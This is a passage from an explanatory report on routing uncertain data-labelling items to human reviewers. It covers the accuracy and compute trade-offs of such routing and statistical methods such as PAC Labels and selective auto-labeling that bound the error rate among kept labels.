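The researchers count every human decision as correct, which accounts for much of the gain. Sending a random 21.7% of items to people would have raised the low-compute model's accuracy to about 75%. The router's choice of items therefore added about 8 points, and the simple confidence rule did nearly as well. The router's clearer advantage was that it saved 66% of the reasoning compute, compared with 55% for the simple rule. The 21.7% review rate excludes the 6,550 labelled examples used to train the router.

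Both models failed on 51% of the items that the router sent to people, compared with 21% of all items. Their shared failures were concentrated in subjective rules, such as whether the product is the main focus of the picture. On rules with a clear answer, such as whether a person appears in the picture, at least one model was always right. Lyu and colleagues use the reviewers' decisions to settle individual cases, clarify the rules and retrain the router.

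### Average quality and individual examples

With a two-stage design, the developer can learn that about 60% of the 1,000 pairs are correct, but not which ones. That is enough to compare two generators, measure a filter's keep rates or decide whether a dataset is good enough to use, but not to clean the dataset. Skywork's pipeline and the experiments with proxy classifiers instead used human labels to improve decisions about individual examples.

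Routing does make those decisions, but it does not guarantee that they are correct. The Wayfair figures imply that about 22% of the items the router left to the models were still wrong.

Other methods limit the errors that remain. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method in which experts first label a random sample, which shows how often the model is wrong at each level of uncertainty. The method uses these results to set an uncertainty threshold, and experts label every example above it. With a chosen probability, such as 95%, at most a chosen share of the labels in the whole dataset are then wrong. Because the whole dataset includes the experts' labels, which count as correct, the error rate among the model's labels can be higher than this limit. If the limit is 5% of 1,000 examples and experts label 600 of them, all 50 permitted errors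 could be among the 400 that the model labelled, an error rate of 12.5%.

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees*, limit errors among the model's own labels. Their method keeps a label only if the model was more certain of it than it usually was of labels known to be wrong, and leaves the rest to people or stronger models. With a target error rate of 5% on a set of hard mathematics problems, 4.72% of the kept labels were wrong, compared with 11.32% for another method.

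The 5% limit on wrong labels applies to the average over repeated uses, so a single batch can exceed it. The proof also assumes that the known mistakes come from the same kind of data as the new examples. Even when the method works as intended, a developer who keeps 10,000 labels should expect up to 500 to be wrong, with no indication of which ones. The wrong labels are also likely to be ones to which the model assigned high confidence.
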